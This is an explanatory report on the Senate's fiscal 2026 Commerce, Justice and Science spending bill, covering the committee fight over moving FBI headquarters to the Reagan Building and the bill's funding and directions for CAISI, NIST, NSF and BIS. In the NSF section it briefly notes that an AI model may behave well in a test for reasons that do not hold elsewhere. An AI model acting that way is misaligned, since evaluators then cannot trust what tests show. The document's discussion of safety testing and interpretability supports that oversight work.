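# The FBI headquarters dispute and the AI provisions in the Senate's Commerce, Justice and Science spending bill for 2026

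## How the spending bill works and why the FBI headquarters was in it

In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee needed two meetings, a week apart, to approve one of its yearly spending bills because senators could not agree on where the FBI's new headquarters should go. The bill also included money for the federal bodies that test AI models, fund AI research and control exports of AI chips. It covered both subjects because Congress funds a few science agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes the AI testers, in the same bill as the Justice Department, which includes the FBI.

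The Senate's Commerce, Justice, Science and Related Agencies (CJS) appropriations bill for fiscal year 2026 (1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026) is S. 2354. Four of the bodies it funds matter for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), an independent agency, funds university research outside medicine, including AI research. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, including those on AI chips.

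### The bill's path through Congress

The process starts with a budget request from the president, which Congress is free to ignore. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration asked for $67.7 billion for the CJS agencies and the Senate committee approved $83.0 billion, by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). (The committee's own headline figure is $79.7 billion. The research service leaves out cancelled balances and some accounting offsets.)

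Each chamber's Appropriations Committee has twelve subcommittees, one of which drafts the CJS bill. In the Senate, the full committee then holds a markup, a meeting where members propose and vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the floor. Senators can amend it again there. The House works on its own version. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it, so House and Senate negotiators settle the differences and each chamber votes on the result.

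When the committee approved S. 2354, it also authorized its chair to offer the text as a replacement for the House's CJS bill, so that the Senate would not need a separate bill. The final agreement, the House's *H.R. 6938*, combined the CJS bill with the energy and water bill and the interior and environment bill. If no law is in place by 1 October, either Congress extends the old funding with a stopgap, called a continuing resolution, or the agencies without money shut down. For fiscal 2025, the stopgap lasted the whole year and held most CJS accounts at their 2024 level.

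Four senators played the main roles in 2025. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, chaired the full committee, and Patty Murray of Washington was its senior Democrat. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, chaired the CJS subcommittee, and its senior Democrat was Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the state that stood to gain or lose the FBI headquarters.

### Bill text, report language and reprogramming

The committee publishes a report with each bill. The one for S. 2354 is Senate Report 119-44, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025). The bill becomes law if Congress passes it and the president signs it, but the report never becomes law. It explains the sums and gives the agencies instructions of varying strength. For example, the committee "directs" the FBI to explain within 90 days why it struggles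 to hire translators of Chinese, but only "urges" it to share more information about threats to state judges.

An agency that ignores report language breaks no law, but it must ask the same senators for money the next year, and they can penalize it. In 2025 the Commerce Department, NASA and NSF failed to submit substantive spending plans, which in this case a statute required, and the committee reduced their freedom to move money between accounts.

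A bill can also make part of a report binding by referring to it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *S. 2354* (2025) would require NSF to spend its education money on the purposes listed in a table in the report, in at least the amounts shown there. Once the House and Senate agree on a final bill, a joint explanatory statement takes over the role of the committee report, with the same limited force.

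Reprogramming means using appropriated money for a purpose other than the one Congress gave it for. Agencies do this fairly often because they can't plan a year's spending exactly, and section 505 of the CJS bill, S. 2354, sets the procedure. An agency must notify the House and Senate Appropriations Committees 30 days before adding more than $500,000 or 5 percent to a program, whichever is less. The threshold is $200,000 for a $4 million program and $500,000 for any program above $10 million. Some changes require notice whatever they cost, including starting a program, ending one, and relocating an office or its employees. The rule also applies to unspent money from earlier years. The bill was still a draft in July 2025, but the previous year's act had a similar provision.

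Section 505 requires notice of a reprogramming but not consent, so a committee cannot stop one under that section just by objecting.

A stricter legal limit later became central to a lawsuit by the State of Maryland and Prince George's County. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) states that an agency may depart from a purpose that appears only in a committee report or budget request, but that if a statute reserves money for a purpose, only another statute can release it. The complaint also distinguishes reprogramming, which moves money within an account, from a transfer, which moves money between accounts and needs express permission in law. This is one side's pleading, but on these points it relies on the federal code and the standard manual of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

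### The search for a new headquarters

The FBI has worked in the J. Edgar Hoover Building on Pennsylvania Avenue since 1974. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office reported crumbling concrete, persistent leaks, security below modern standards and too little room for the staff, many of whom worked in other buildings around the region. The parties to the dispute agree on little besides the building's condition. In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal real estate, sent Congress its formal proposal for a replacement, the *Prospectus*, which listed failing pipes, eroding basement slabs and computer infrastructure with hardly any room to grow.

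In December 2011, a Senate committee set the first requirements for a new FBI headquarters. The site had to be federally owned, have the highest level of security and, as far as feasible, be within 2 miles of a Metro station and 2.5 miles of the Capital Beltway, the ring road around Washington. These requirements favored the suburbs, and in 2014 GSA shortlisted three sites there: Greenbelt and Landover, both in Prince George's County, Maryland, and Springfield, Virginia.

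GSA and the FBI asked for $1.4 billion in 2016, but Congress provided only $523 million in the 2017 spending act, and the two agencies cancelled the project in July 2017 for lack of funds. The first Trump administration then proposed to demolish the Hoover Building and build a new headquarters on the same site. Democrats in Congress blocked the funding for that plan, according to Government Executive's *Plans to move FBI headquarters to Reagan Building blocked by federal judge*.

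Congress revived the suburban plan in 2022, this time writing the shortlist into law. Two spending acts passed that year, for fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, direct that GSA "shall select a site from one of the three listed" in its 2016 proposal. The later act also required GSA to consult Maryland and Virginia separately before going ahead. Because both instructions are law, no committee could waive them by letter.

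The two states competed hard. Maryland offered $250 million for transport works, and Prince George's County offered $107 million for a parking garage and transit facilities at Greenbelt. GSA judged the sites on five criteria: closeness to places the FBI works with, transport, flexibility and schedule risk, sustainable and equitable development, and cost. A panel of three government employees reported in August 2023. Nina Albert, the GSA official responsible for the final decision, chose Greenbelt on 30 September in a 38-page document, and GSA announced the choice on 9 November.

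Congress added another $200 million in March 2024, when the choice of site was already public. That month, GSA told Congress it expected to acquire the land by fiscal 2025. In November 2024, its staff were still arranging access to state-owned land at the site for preliminary work.

### The Reagan Building

President Trump promised in March 2025 to stop the move. In a speech at the Justice Department, he called Maryland a "liberal state," according to CBS News' *Judge blocks plan to move FBI headquarters to Reagan Building*. The television station WMAR quoted him as saying that the FBI and the Justice Department "have to be near each other." He was still talking then about a new building on the Hoover site. GSA says it changed its mind in April, when it and the FBI concluded that they could instead renovate the Ronald Reagan Building, a federal office complex a few blocks away that the US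 Agency for International Development had just left.

The two agencies made the decision public on 1 July 2025. GSA's *FBI Announces New Headquarters in Washington, DC* (2025) gives cost and speed as the reasons: a suburban campus would take years and cost billions, and leaving the Hoover Building would avoid more than $300 million in overdue repairs. The location was an attraction too. The Reagan Building keeps FBI leaders close to the Justice Department and the White House, as Bloomberg Law's *FBI to Keep Headquarters in Washington as Lawmakers Protest* (2025) pointed out the same day. (The Greenbelt plan would have left 750 to 1,000 FBI staff downtown in any case.)

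GSA first gave cost estimates in the September prospectus. It estimated that the Reagan Building would cost $1.60 billion over 30 years in present value, compared with $2.43 billion for new construction, and that the renovation would be finished in fiscal 2030. The $831 million saving is large, about a third of the cost of new construction, but well short of the "billions of dollars on new construction" that a GSA official had promised in July.

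The estimate also looks uncertain. GSA's share of the renovation is $844 million, almost exactly what it had left over from the Greenbelt project, and the prospectus warns that the budget may change once the FBI has specified its needs, as one would expect if the budget were based on the available money rather than on a design. Maryland and Prince George's County add that less than three weeks before the announcement, GSA had proposed replacing the Reagan Building's fire protection system for $95 million and repairing leaks for $36 million. They also doubt that the FBI can make a building with private tenants, 8 miles from the Beltway, secure enough. WTOP's *Trump administration picks new DC location for FBI headquarters* quotes Virginia's senators, whose state had lost the headquarters to Greenbelt in 2023, calling the plan "a hasty, improvised approach."

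GSA had a good argument on one point. The money Congress had set aside would not pay for a new campus, so building one in Greenbelt depended on further appropriations that Congress might never approve.

But none of this dealt with the 2022 laws. The Reagan Building was not one of the three sites. GSA said the building had not been available when the search began, which explains why it wasn't on the shortlist but doesn't give GSA the power to choose a site that wasn't on it. A federal judge ruled against the administration on this ground in August 2026.

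### Two pots of money

The administration meant to pay for the renovation with money that Congress had already provided, from two separate pots.

| | FBI money | GSA money |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $555 million | $843,769,886 |
| Origin | $180 million from the 2016 act, $323 million from the 2017 act, $52 million from other FBI balances | $850 million from four acts between 2015 and 2024, less about $6 million already spent |
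| Step toward the Reagan Building | Reprogramming notice of 1 July 2025 | Request of 19 September 2025 to transfer the money from construction to repairs |
| Senate subcommittee | CJS | Financial Services and General Government |

The CJS subcommittee therefore oversees only the smaller pot of money. Within it, the $323 million has the clearest legal restriction, because the 2017 act explicitly reserves it for a "new" consolidated headquarters. Maryland and Prince George's County identify no such wording for the other $232 million.

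S. 2354 had almost nothing to do with the FBI headquarters. It included $15 million for all FBI construction, half the previous year's amount, and the FBI pages of the committee report contain no instruction about the headquarters. The dispute reached the bill through money from earlier years and the 1 July notice, which put $555 million before Moran's subcommittee nine days ahead of the full committee's markup. The money "doesn't belong in our account," Moran said at the markup, according to Roll Call's *FBI headquarters fight stymies spending bill in Senate*.

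The bill gave Van Hollen a chance to intervene, and he prepared an amendment to block money for any site other than Greenbelt. A restriction in the bill's text would stop the FBI if it became law, which neither an objection to the notice nor a sentence in the committee report would have done.

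## The committee votes of 10 and 17 July 2025

On the morning of Thursday 10 July, the committee met to approve three of its twelve spending bills. It has 15 Republicans and 14 Democrats, so one Republican vote can give the Democrats a majority. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska provided that vote for Van Hollen's amendment, and a week later she voted to remove it.

### What the amendment would have done

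The text would have barred the FBI from using its construction account or its salaries and expenses account to move its headquarters from the Hoover Building to anywhere except Greenbelt, according to a letter of 15 July to Attorney General Pam Bondi (Van Hollen, 2025). The ban covered money left over from earlier years, which was the money at issue, and ruled out reprogramming or cancelling the funds for that purpose.

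Some press accounts made the amendment sound broader. States Newsroom's *Spending bill stalls in US Senate amid fight over Maryland* (2025) says it barred any federal funding for such a move, and WTOP's *Senate panel takes major step to keep FBI headquarters in DC* says it blocked $1.4 billion, which is roughly the FBI and GSA money combined. By Van Hollen's description, the amendment applied only to the FBI's accounts. GSA could still have tried to spend its share on the Reagan Building, but the FBI could not have used its own accounts to move in.

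The amendment also would not have got anything built in Greenbelt. It restricted existing money without adding any, and the FBI could have complied by staying where it was.

### The debate on 10 July

Van Hollen focused mostly on Congress's control of spending rather than the merits of Greenbelt. Both parties had provided the money for whichever site won the competition. If an administration could redirect it afterwards, he said, projects in any other state could be next. He called the plan in effect a rescission, a cancellation of money Congress has already approved. The word probably had some force that week, because the Senate was days away from voting on Trump's request to cancel $9.4 billion, the main subject of Tully-McManus and Scholtes's *Vote-a-rama No. 4* (2025). The Banner reported that Patty Murray had raised the same worry in her opening remarks, asking how the parties could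 work together if one of them passed partisan cuts to bipartisan deals.

In The Hill's *Senate committee votes to block Trump FBI headquarters move*, he also criticized the administration's preparation, saying that nobody had analyzed the FBI's security requirements, its mission requirements, the law on what the Reagan Building is for, or what would happen to the building's current tenants.

Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, said it was "absolutely not true" that there had been no risk assessment, according to WTOP's *Maryland Sen. Van Hollen blocks Trump plan to keep FBI headquarters* (2025). He added that the building had often hosted presidents and foreign dignitaries, but protecting a visiting president for an afternoon is a different problem from housing the FBI for decades. Murkowski said a week later that GSA had finished an initial assessment but that a third party had not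 completed its security review. So Mullin seems to have been right that some assessment existed, and Van Hollen had good reason to say that the security question was still open.

Mullin's better argument was that the FBI knows what it needs and would not put its own people in danger, so senators should not "micromanage" its choice of site. Van Hollen replied, according to Roll Call, that the committee would be "upholding a decision that was made by the FBI and by the GSA" rather than choosing a site itself.

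This was a good reply, but it overstated the FBI's role. GSA made the final choice in 2023, and Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, pointed out that one of the people responsible for reviewing it had worked for the Washington transit authority, which owned the Greenbelt land. An inspector general agreed to investigate, according to The Hill. By July 2025 the FBI's new leadership wanted the Reagan Building, so deferring to the FBI favored Mullin's side. Van Hollen's case was stronger when he relied on the completed competition and Congress's past decisions.

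Moran objected to the committee taking any position on the location. "It's not an appropriations process," he said in The Hill's *Senators hit funding snag over Trump FBI headquarters move*. He added that the committee had never designated a site. No spending law names Greenbelt, but the 2022 laws that limited GSA to three sites were themselves spending laws, so Congress had already used appropriations to restrict the choice. John Hoeven of North Dakota was more direct, saying that Republicans supported the move to the Reagan Building and so could not support a bill that prevented it.

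Murkowski was undecided for much of the debate. She had thought the location was settled long ago, and she wanted to know how the administration had concluded that the Reagan Building was secure enough and whether its analysis went back more than a couple of months. She suggested that Van Hollen withdraw the amendment until the committee had heard from the FBI. Collins then offered a briefing from the FBI director, Kash Patel, and another chance to propose the amendment on the Senate floor.

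Van Hollen declined, as he wanted the committee to block the money first and reconsider if the FBI persuaded it. Senators could have had their briefing either way, but under Collins's offer the administration's plan would have gone ahead unless Van Hollen found a majority later, while under his own proposal the FBI would have had to win over the committee. Murkowski then voted with all 14 Democrats, and the amendment passed 15 to 14.

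### How the bill lost its majority

The committee had already voted on the bill. SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Appropriators Poised to Reject Proposed NASA Budget Cuts, But…* explains that the committee, unusually, votes on bills at the start of a meeting and lets senators change their votes if they dislike an amendment that passes later. The first tally on the CJS bill was 21 to 6, a figure Axios also reports. Murkowski's account fits this order, since she spoke of colleagues who had voted yes "at the beginning" and were now voting no.

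The 21 votes were therefore for the bill without the headquarters provision. At least six must have come from Democrats, because the committee has only 15 Republicans.

After the amendment passed, Collins gave Moran and Van Hollen a few hours to find a compromise. They failed, and Republicans began to change their votes to no. Mullin called the amendment a "poison pill" that would defeat the bill on the Senate floor if not in committee. Collins also switched, as did Murkowski, whose vote had given the 14 Democrats their majority on the amendment. That left them without the one Republican vote they needed to pass the amended bill.

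Senators of both parties changed their votes that day, and Murkowski described the result as "total confusion." Collins said the two sides could not reach an agreement in the time available. According to *Senate's bipartisan spending plans hit speed bump* (Picon, 2025), she recessed the committee without setting a date to resume once she saw that the bill lacked the votes to advance. She said it was sad that one issue was sinking a bill with strong bipartisan support.

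The committee approved the other two bills on the agenda, the agriculture bill unanimously and the bill for Congress's own operations by 27 to 1.

### The week between the meetings

In his letter to Bondi, Van Hollen formally objected to the Justice Department's reprogramming notice of 1 July. He argued that Congress had provided the money for planning, design and other early work at the chosen suburban site, that the 2022 law limited GSA to the three candidates, and that the Reagan Building had not won a competition. He also cited the committee's vote for his amendment and said he expected the department "to take no further action."

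Section 505 does not require consent, so Van Hollen was relying on custom. His office wrote in *Van Hollen Statement on Partisan Reversal by Appropriations Committee Republicans* that administrations typically get the subcommittee's approval before going ahead and had respected this practice in the past. But Van Hollen signed the objection alone. The department would have found it much harder to ignore if Moran had also signed, but Moran did not want the subcommittee to take a side. The result of the committee vote that Van Hollen cited in support stood for only two more days.

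Meanwhile Republicans were trying to win Murkowski back. Patel spoke with her for an hour about how the administration had reached its decision. According to an unnamed source in The Hill's *GOP senators appear to have deal to allow FBI to stay*, she wanted to be sure the decision was not a sudden choice by Trump or Patel based on the building's look or location. They also discussed what GSA had weighed and the advantages of avoiding new construction in Maryland, which could take more than a decade. The source said Patel's answers satisfied her.

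Patel had been making the cost argument in public for months. In May he dismissed the Maryland plan as "fantasies" and put its price at $5 billion, according to The New York Sun's *Senate GOP Clears Roadblock for Kash Patel and FBI To Move Out*.

Collins had offered a briefing by the FBI director in exchange for withdrawing the amendment. Some Republican senators then met the director, but Van Hollen complained that he was not included and so could not ask why the government had abandoned Greenbelt. By Wednesday 16 July the Republicans believed they had the votes. A senator told The Hill that the plan was to "rewind the script" and take up the bill as it was before the amendment.

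### The votes of 17 July

The committee had to vote to remove the provision. Moran proposed an amendment to strike it, arguing that it had cost the bill the votes it needed to leave the committee. According to Space Foundation's *Senate Committee on Appropriations "Full Committee Markup of Military Construction, Veterans Affairs* (2025), he said that the previous week's failure was not Van Hollen's fault and that he had no personal objection to a senator standing up for his state. He wanted a bill that could get 60 votes on the Senate floor, the number that most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster. Republicans held 53 seats, so the bill would need at least seven votes from the other side.

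Van Hollen answered that the committee should be "preserving decisions that we previously made," according to The Banner. He reminded the committee of the first Trump administration's plan to rebuild on the Hoover site. States Newsroom's *US Senate spending panel axes provision moving FBI headquarters to Maryland* (2025) reports that an inspector general later found that the plan was unclear about security and lacked information that the FBI had. That finding was a reason to wait for the outside review, though it doesn't show that the Reagan Building was unsafe.

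Murkowski said that her questions had been answered, though she still had "reservations about the move." She was not convinced that anyone yet had enough information to know whether the Reagan Building was the best location, and she warned the administration against moving quickly. But she did not think Congress should lock the FBI into Greenbelt, and she could not let the whole bill fail over one issue. She changed her vote, but her view of the building had apparently not changed as much. The security review she had asked about was still unfinished, so she probably switched in large part to save the bill.

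The committee adopted Moran's amendment by 15 to 14 in a party-line vote. Murkowski was the only senator who had changed position since the previous week's vote on the provision.

Democrats also lost a vote that day, by 14 to 15, on an amendment by Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin to remedy the administration's cancellation of thousands of NSF grants. A week earlier the committee had rejected a similar proposal by Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire (Space Foundation, *Senate Committee on Appropriations Markup*, 2025). Like the headquarters dispute, these amendments concerned whether the administration could undo spending that Congress had already approved.

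The committee then approved the bill by 19 to 10. States Newsroom reported 20 to 9, but the official roll call in the committee report and the committee's announcement both give 19 to 10. Axios reported that senators were again changing their votes, which may explain the difference. The roll call lists all 15 Republicans as voting yes, along with four Democrats: Shaheen, Chris Coons of Delaware, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Jon Ossoff of Georgia. Murray, Baldwin and Van Hollen voted no. Van Hollen had helped to draft the bill and a week earlier had called it "a good bill" on science and commerce, apart from the headquarters.

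Removing the provision got the bill out of committee but did not restore its earlier support. At least six Democrats voted for the bill in the first tally on 10 July, but only four did on 17 July. The committee could still agree on other subjects. At the same meeting it approved the military construction and veterans bill by 26 to 3, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Advance Funding Bills Despite FBI Headquarters Rift* (2025), though the article also described "ill will" over spending.

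The week's dispute did not change the bill's total, which was the same at both meetings. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Committee Approves FY 2026 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2025) lists $9 billion for NSF, the same amount senators had described on 10 July.

Van Hollen called the outcome backwards because a bipartisan amendment had stalled the bill and a partisan vote had allowed it to advance. The amendment was bipartisan by a single Republican vote, and no Democrats voted to remove it.

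The committee report's paragraph on FBI construction did not mention the headquarters, so the committee neither endorsed the Reagan Building there nor told the FBI to stop. Van Hollen still had some leverage. He warned that the $555 million was only a down payment and that the FBI would have to return to the same committee for more. He could also hinder the bill on the Senate floor. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Fails to Tee Up Vote to Fund Justice Dept* (2025) reported that the headquarters dispute kept the bill out of a larger spending package there two weeks later.

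## What the committee gave and asked of the AI agencies

The bill the committee approved on 17 July would have kept funding for NIST and NSF far above the president's request but given BIS much less than he asked for. CAISI has no row in the table below because its money comes from NIST's research account.

| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | President's request | Committee | Change from 2025 |
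|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | 1,156.9 | 833.4 | 1,604.5 | +447.6 |
| NIST research account | 857.2 | 708.7 | 1,006.6 | +149.5 |
| NSF | 9,060.0 | 3,903.2 | 9,000.0 | −60.0 |
| BIS | 191.0 | 303.0 | 211.0 | +20.0 |

The figures for the president's request come from the Congressional Research Service, since the committee left them out of its own report.

### Where NIST's increase went

The committee raised NIST's budget by 39 percent, but two thirds of the new money, $298 million, was for construction, mostly of buildings that don't belong to NIST. These were earmarks, projects that individual senators request for particular institutions, usually in their own states. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky got $70 million for a bioscience center at the University of Louisville, Murray got $50 million for a research center at Washington State University, and Collins got $45 million for a health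 science complex at the University of Maine.

In the bill text, the Senate Appropriations Committee also reserved $149,469,000 of the research account for earmarks, which equals the account's entire increase. Across both accounts, earmarks made up about 91 percent of NIST's increase. The other $40 million of the increase was for repairing NIST's own facilities, including its main campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, according to the committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*. The American Institute of Physics's budget tracker, *FY2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2025), normally leaves out earmarks because they so often distort NIST's totals.

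The committee proposed keeping NIST's research account at $857 million, excluding earmarks, the same level as in 2024 and 2025. That was more generous than the president's request, which would have cut the account by about 17 percent.

At least five of the research earmarks were for AI. They include $3 million that Mullin requested for work on secure "physical AI" at the University of Tulsa, and $1.5 million for a center on trustworthy AI at Old Dominion University in Virginia. The five add up to $9.8 million, more than the committee gave CAISI.

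### CAISI's $6 million

The committee provided $6 million for CAISI to work on AI research, standards and testing. It separately provided enough to keep NIST's "AI-research base activities" at their fiscal 2024 level.

The committee did not state the base in dollars, but the final law gives a rough idea of its size. In a letter about the following year's budget, Members of the U.S. House (2026) wrote that Congress had provided $55 million for NIST's AI work, including $10 million for CAISI. That leaves about $45 million for the rest of that work, though the Senate committee may have counted the base differently.

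The text doesn't settle whether the $6 million was the center's whole budget. Congress had allowed up to $10 million for setting up the institute in fiscal 2024. If the committee counted that money as part of the 2024 base, the $6 million came on top of it, which would fit its stated aim "to further expand" the work. If not, the center's funding would have fallen by as much as 40 percent, which would conflict with that aim. The second reading seems more natural because the committee named no other sum for CAISI.

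The committee had been more ambitious a year earlier. MeriTalk reported that the committee's fiscal 2025 bill would have fully funded the Biden administration's initial request for the institute. Congress passed the full-year stopgap instead.

The $6 million also looks small next to the work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, later estimated that even a limited version of CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. The committee's $6 million would have covered less than a quarter of that. IFP's estimate covers the tasks that the Trump administration gave the center, including those in the AI Action Plan, rather than the committee's list, but that list was also long.

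CAISI had one other source of money, a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which makes it worth about $5 million a year, nearly as much as the committee's contribution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources," according to FedScoop (2026).

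The $6 million also had weaker legal protection than the earmarks in the same account. The bill reserves the earmarked money and forbids NIST to transfer it for any other purpose. It doesn't mention CAISI, whose $6 million appears only in the committee report. If the bill had passed in this form, NIST could have moved money from CAISI to another laboratory after notifying the appropriations committees, but it could not have moved the University of Tulsa's $3 million earmark.

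### What the verbs mean

None of the committee's AI instructions is law, but the verb usually shows how strongly the committee felt:

- "Provides" sets a sum. Under section 505, NIST would have to give notice if it cut CAISI's by 5 percent, or $300,000.
- "Directs" is the strongest verb for a task. The committee expects the agency to comply and may penalize it if it doesn't.
- "Encourages" and "urges" are requests. An agency can consider one, decide against it and still have done what the committee asked. "Urges" sounds more pressing but doesn't bind the agency any further.

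The committee also "supports" some projects and is "pleased" with others. This wording signals that an agency's current work has backing in Congress, which can help when the White House wants to cut the budget, but it doesn't require the agency to do anything new.

### What the committee directed NIST to do

The Senate Appropriations Committee directed NIST to prioritize evaluating, auditing and red-teaming AI capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm." Red-teaming means deliberately trying to get a model to do something dangerous. The committee named cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear security as areas of concern, and praised NIST for asking the public how to design red-teaming exercises for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

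This direction mattered because NIST had plenty of other AI testing to do. In the next paragraph, the committee supported evaluations of accuracy, robustness and interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings) and directed NIST to coordinate them with other agencies, universities and companies. A center with $6 million can't do all of this well. By using the word "prioritize," the committee told NIST what to do first and gave the staff working on catastrophic risks something to cite if their superiors preferred other work. The committee also put "AI Safety" in the paragraph's heading, although the administration had just removed "safety" from the center's name.

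The committee also directed NIST to assess what AI models from "foreign adversaries," including China, can do and what risks they pose to national security. NIST was to develop evaluation tools, secure testing sites, and methods for comparing foreign models with American ones. It was also to track the computing power, access to data and better algorithms that drive progress.

This is probably the easiest of the large tasks. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so NIST can download and test those models without the developers' help. The task also fits the administration's interest in competition with China.

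The committee also directed NIST to publish "regular unclassified assessments" of AI capabilities around the world and their security risks, without saying how often. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, later wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, the most capable ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If the reports were right, the order went against at least the spirit of the committee's direction.

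The last major direction concerned gene synthesis. Companies make DNA to order, and screening is meant to stop customers from buying the genes of dangerous pathogens. AI could help someone design sequences that the screening misses. NIST had signed a two-year research agreement with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit, to develop screening and safety tools against this kind of misuse. The committee directed NIST to concentrate, at a minimum, on pathogens that could cause a pandemic and on genes from those pathogens that are hazardous in themselves or could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. It provided no separate money for this work.

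### What it only encouraged

The committee only encouraged NIST to build the infrastructure and capacity to test "the most capable AI models" before their release, and to "work towards" doing so with industry partners in fiscal 2026. NIST could have satisfied this by making some progress, even if it tested no unreleased models by the end of the year.

This may have been the most valuable item on the list for safety. If testers find a dangerous capability before release, the developer can still add safeguards or delay the launch. After release, testers can mostly only warn people, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

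The committee may have chosen the softer verb because NIST needs AI companies' cooperation to get hold of an unreleased model, and an instruction to NIST doesn't bind the companies. But the committee could still have directed NIST to build the capacity and to ask the companies for access.

Several other requests concerned synthetic content, meaning images, audio, video and text that AI has generated or altered. The committee supported a national database of such content to help government and industry check whether material is authentic. It encouraged NIST to hold a prize competition within a year for new ways to detect AI-generated content, test watermarks and trace a file's origin. It also encouraged research on AI-driven fraud and scams, and wider testing of facial recognition systems across demographic groups and settings.

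The committee gave NIST a long list of tasks but left little way to tell whether NIST had done them. It set no deadline for any of the directions on catastrophic risk, foreign models or gene synthesis, and didn't require a report or briefing on them. By contrast, in the same report it gave the Patent and Trademark Office 90 days to explain how it would reduce inventors' uncertainty over its guidance on AI-assisted inventions. The committee also addressed its testing instructions to NIST rather than to CAISI, so NIST's leaders could decide which part of the agency did the work.

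### The National Science Foundation

The president's request for NSF was the most drastic of the three, a cut of 57 percent, but the committee cut the agency by less than 1 percent. The research account stayed at $7.18 billion. Construction and major equipment rose by $116 million, while education fell by $172 million, or 15 percent, and administration by $4 million.

Within the research account, the committee provided "not less than" the fiscal 2024 level for AI research, again without a dollar figure. NSF could exceed this floor by taking money from other fields, but the committee set similar floors for quantum science, the social sciences and several observatories, and in a flat budget each floor makes it harder to increase anything else. The AI floor also didn't require NSF to fund particular projects, so NSF could have met it while cancelling existing AI grants, as long as it spent the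 money on new ones. The committee had voted down Baldwin's amendment on cancelled grants.

The committee gave $30 million to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot, the only AI program at NSF with its own sum. NSF runs the pilot with the Energy Department and companies, and it gives researchers access to computing power that their universities often can't afford. Academic work on large models depends on this access, because researchers who can't run a model themselves can study only what its developer lets them see.

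The committee did not commit to a permanent program, but it asked NSF for a briefing on the pilot within 90 days of the bill becoming law. NSF would have to describe the pilot's progress, explain what a full version would need, and say how much money it expected to seek in later years.

The committee encouraged NSF to fund interpretability research, which studies why models produce the outputs they do. This work could help safety testers, since a model may behave well in a test for reasons that won't hold elsewhere, and its answers alone may not reveal this. The committee suggested using a pilot program that Congress authorized in 2020 for fast-moving research topics. But it set aside no money for interpretability, so those proposals would have to compete with everything else under the AI floor.

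The committee also encouraged NSF to support AI training for researchers at all career stages and for students outside computer science, with outreach to community colleges and minority-serving institutions. It encouraged social scientists and ethicists to help write practical guidelines for organizations that deploy AI. These requests were somewhat at odds with the 15 percent cut to the education account, although research money could have paid for some of the training.

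### BIS and the chip rules

BIS was the only one of the three agencies that the president wanted to expand. He requested an increase of $112 million, or 59 percent, and the committee approved $20 million. The bureau's budget had been $191 million since fiscal 2023. The increase was somewhat better than it looks, because the committee also replaced $20 million of emergency funding in the 2025 budget with regular funding. But it was still modest for an agency that has to catch chip smugglers around the world, and the committee did not explain why it gave so much less than the president had requested.

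The committee also allowed the increase to be spent on more than chip controls. Its summary of the bill says the BIS budget supports enforcing export controls on Russia and Belarus, as well as strict controls on advanced technology, such as semiconductors, for users in China.

The largest recent change in chip policy got only a short paragraph. The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025. It would have required licenses to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with few limits for close allies, caps for most other countries and a near-total ban for adversaries such as China. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

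The committee noted the withdrawal and urged the Commerce Department to "balance commercial interest with national security." It did not praise or criticize the decision or ask for a replacement, so the department could have cited the paragraph in support of almost any policy on chips. If anything, the committee leaned toward exports, adding that American leadership requires a competitive presence abroad.

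The committee was more demanding about other BIS rules. It directed the bureau to brief it within 15 days on the effects of a rule on firearms exports, and it asked for a briefing within 30 days on a rule affecting flow cytometers, machines that analyze cells. It could easily have asked for a briefing on AI chips too, but it didn't. Perhaps senators disagreed about what should replace the diffusion rule and settled for a sentence nobody would oppose.

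On smuggling, the committee was more specific. It described illegal exports of advanced semiconductors and AI chips as a growing threat to national security, and encouraged BIS to set up a program to reward and protect whistleblowers. It directed the Commerce Department to deliver a framework for the program within 120 days of the bill becoming law. The framework would have to cover:

- whether it is feasible to pay people who voluntarily provide original information about violations;
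- who would be eligible, and how BIS would decide on rewards;
- how BIS would coordinate with other agencies;
- how it would protect whistleblowers' identity and safety;
- how much money it would need to run and oversee the program.

BIS would pay only if a tip led to a successful enforcement action. This protects the government from paying for useless tips, but an informant could risk a career and then wait years for a reward that might never come. The success of such a program would therefore depend heavily on strong protection of informants' identities.

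The idea is appealing for a small agency because smugglers can hide a shipment's destination behind shell companies and false paperwork. Inspectors may not see through these, but an employee of the seller or the shipping company might. The committee also encouraged BIS to create secure channels for tips and to assign people to investigate them. The committee's small funding increase for BIS worked against this proposal, since tips could pile up without enough investigators.

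BIS may not have needed new permission to pay informants. The bill's paragraph on the bureau already lets it spend money on "awards of compensation to informers" under the 2018 export control law. The committee thought BIS lacked an organized program with published criteria, protections and staff.

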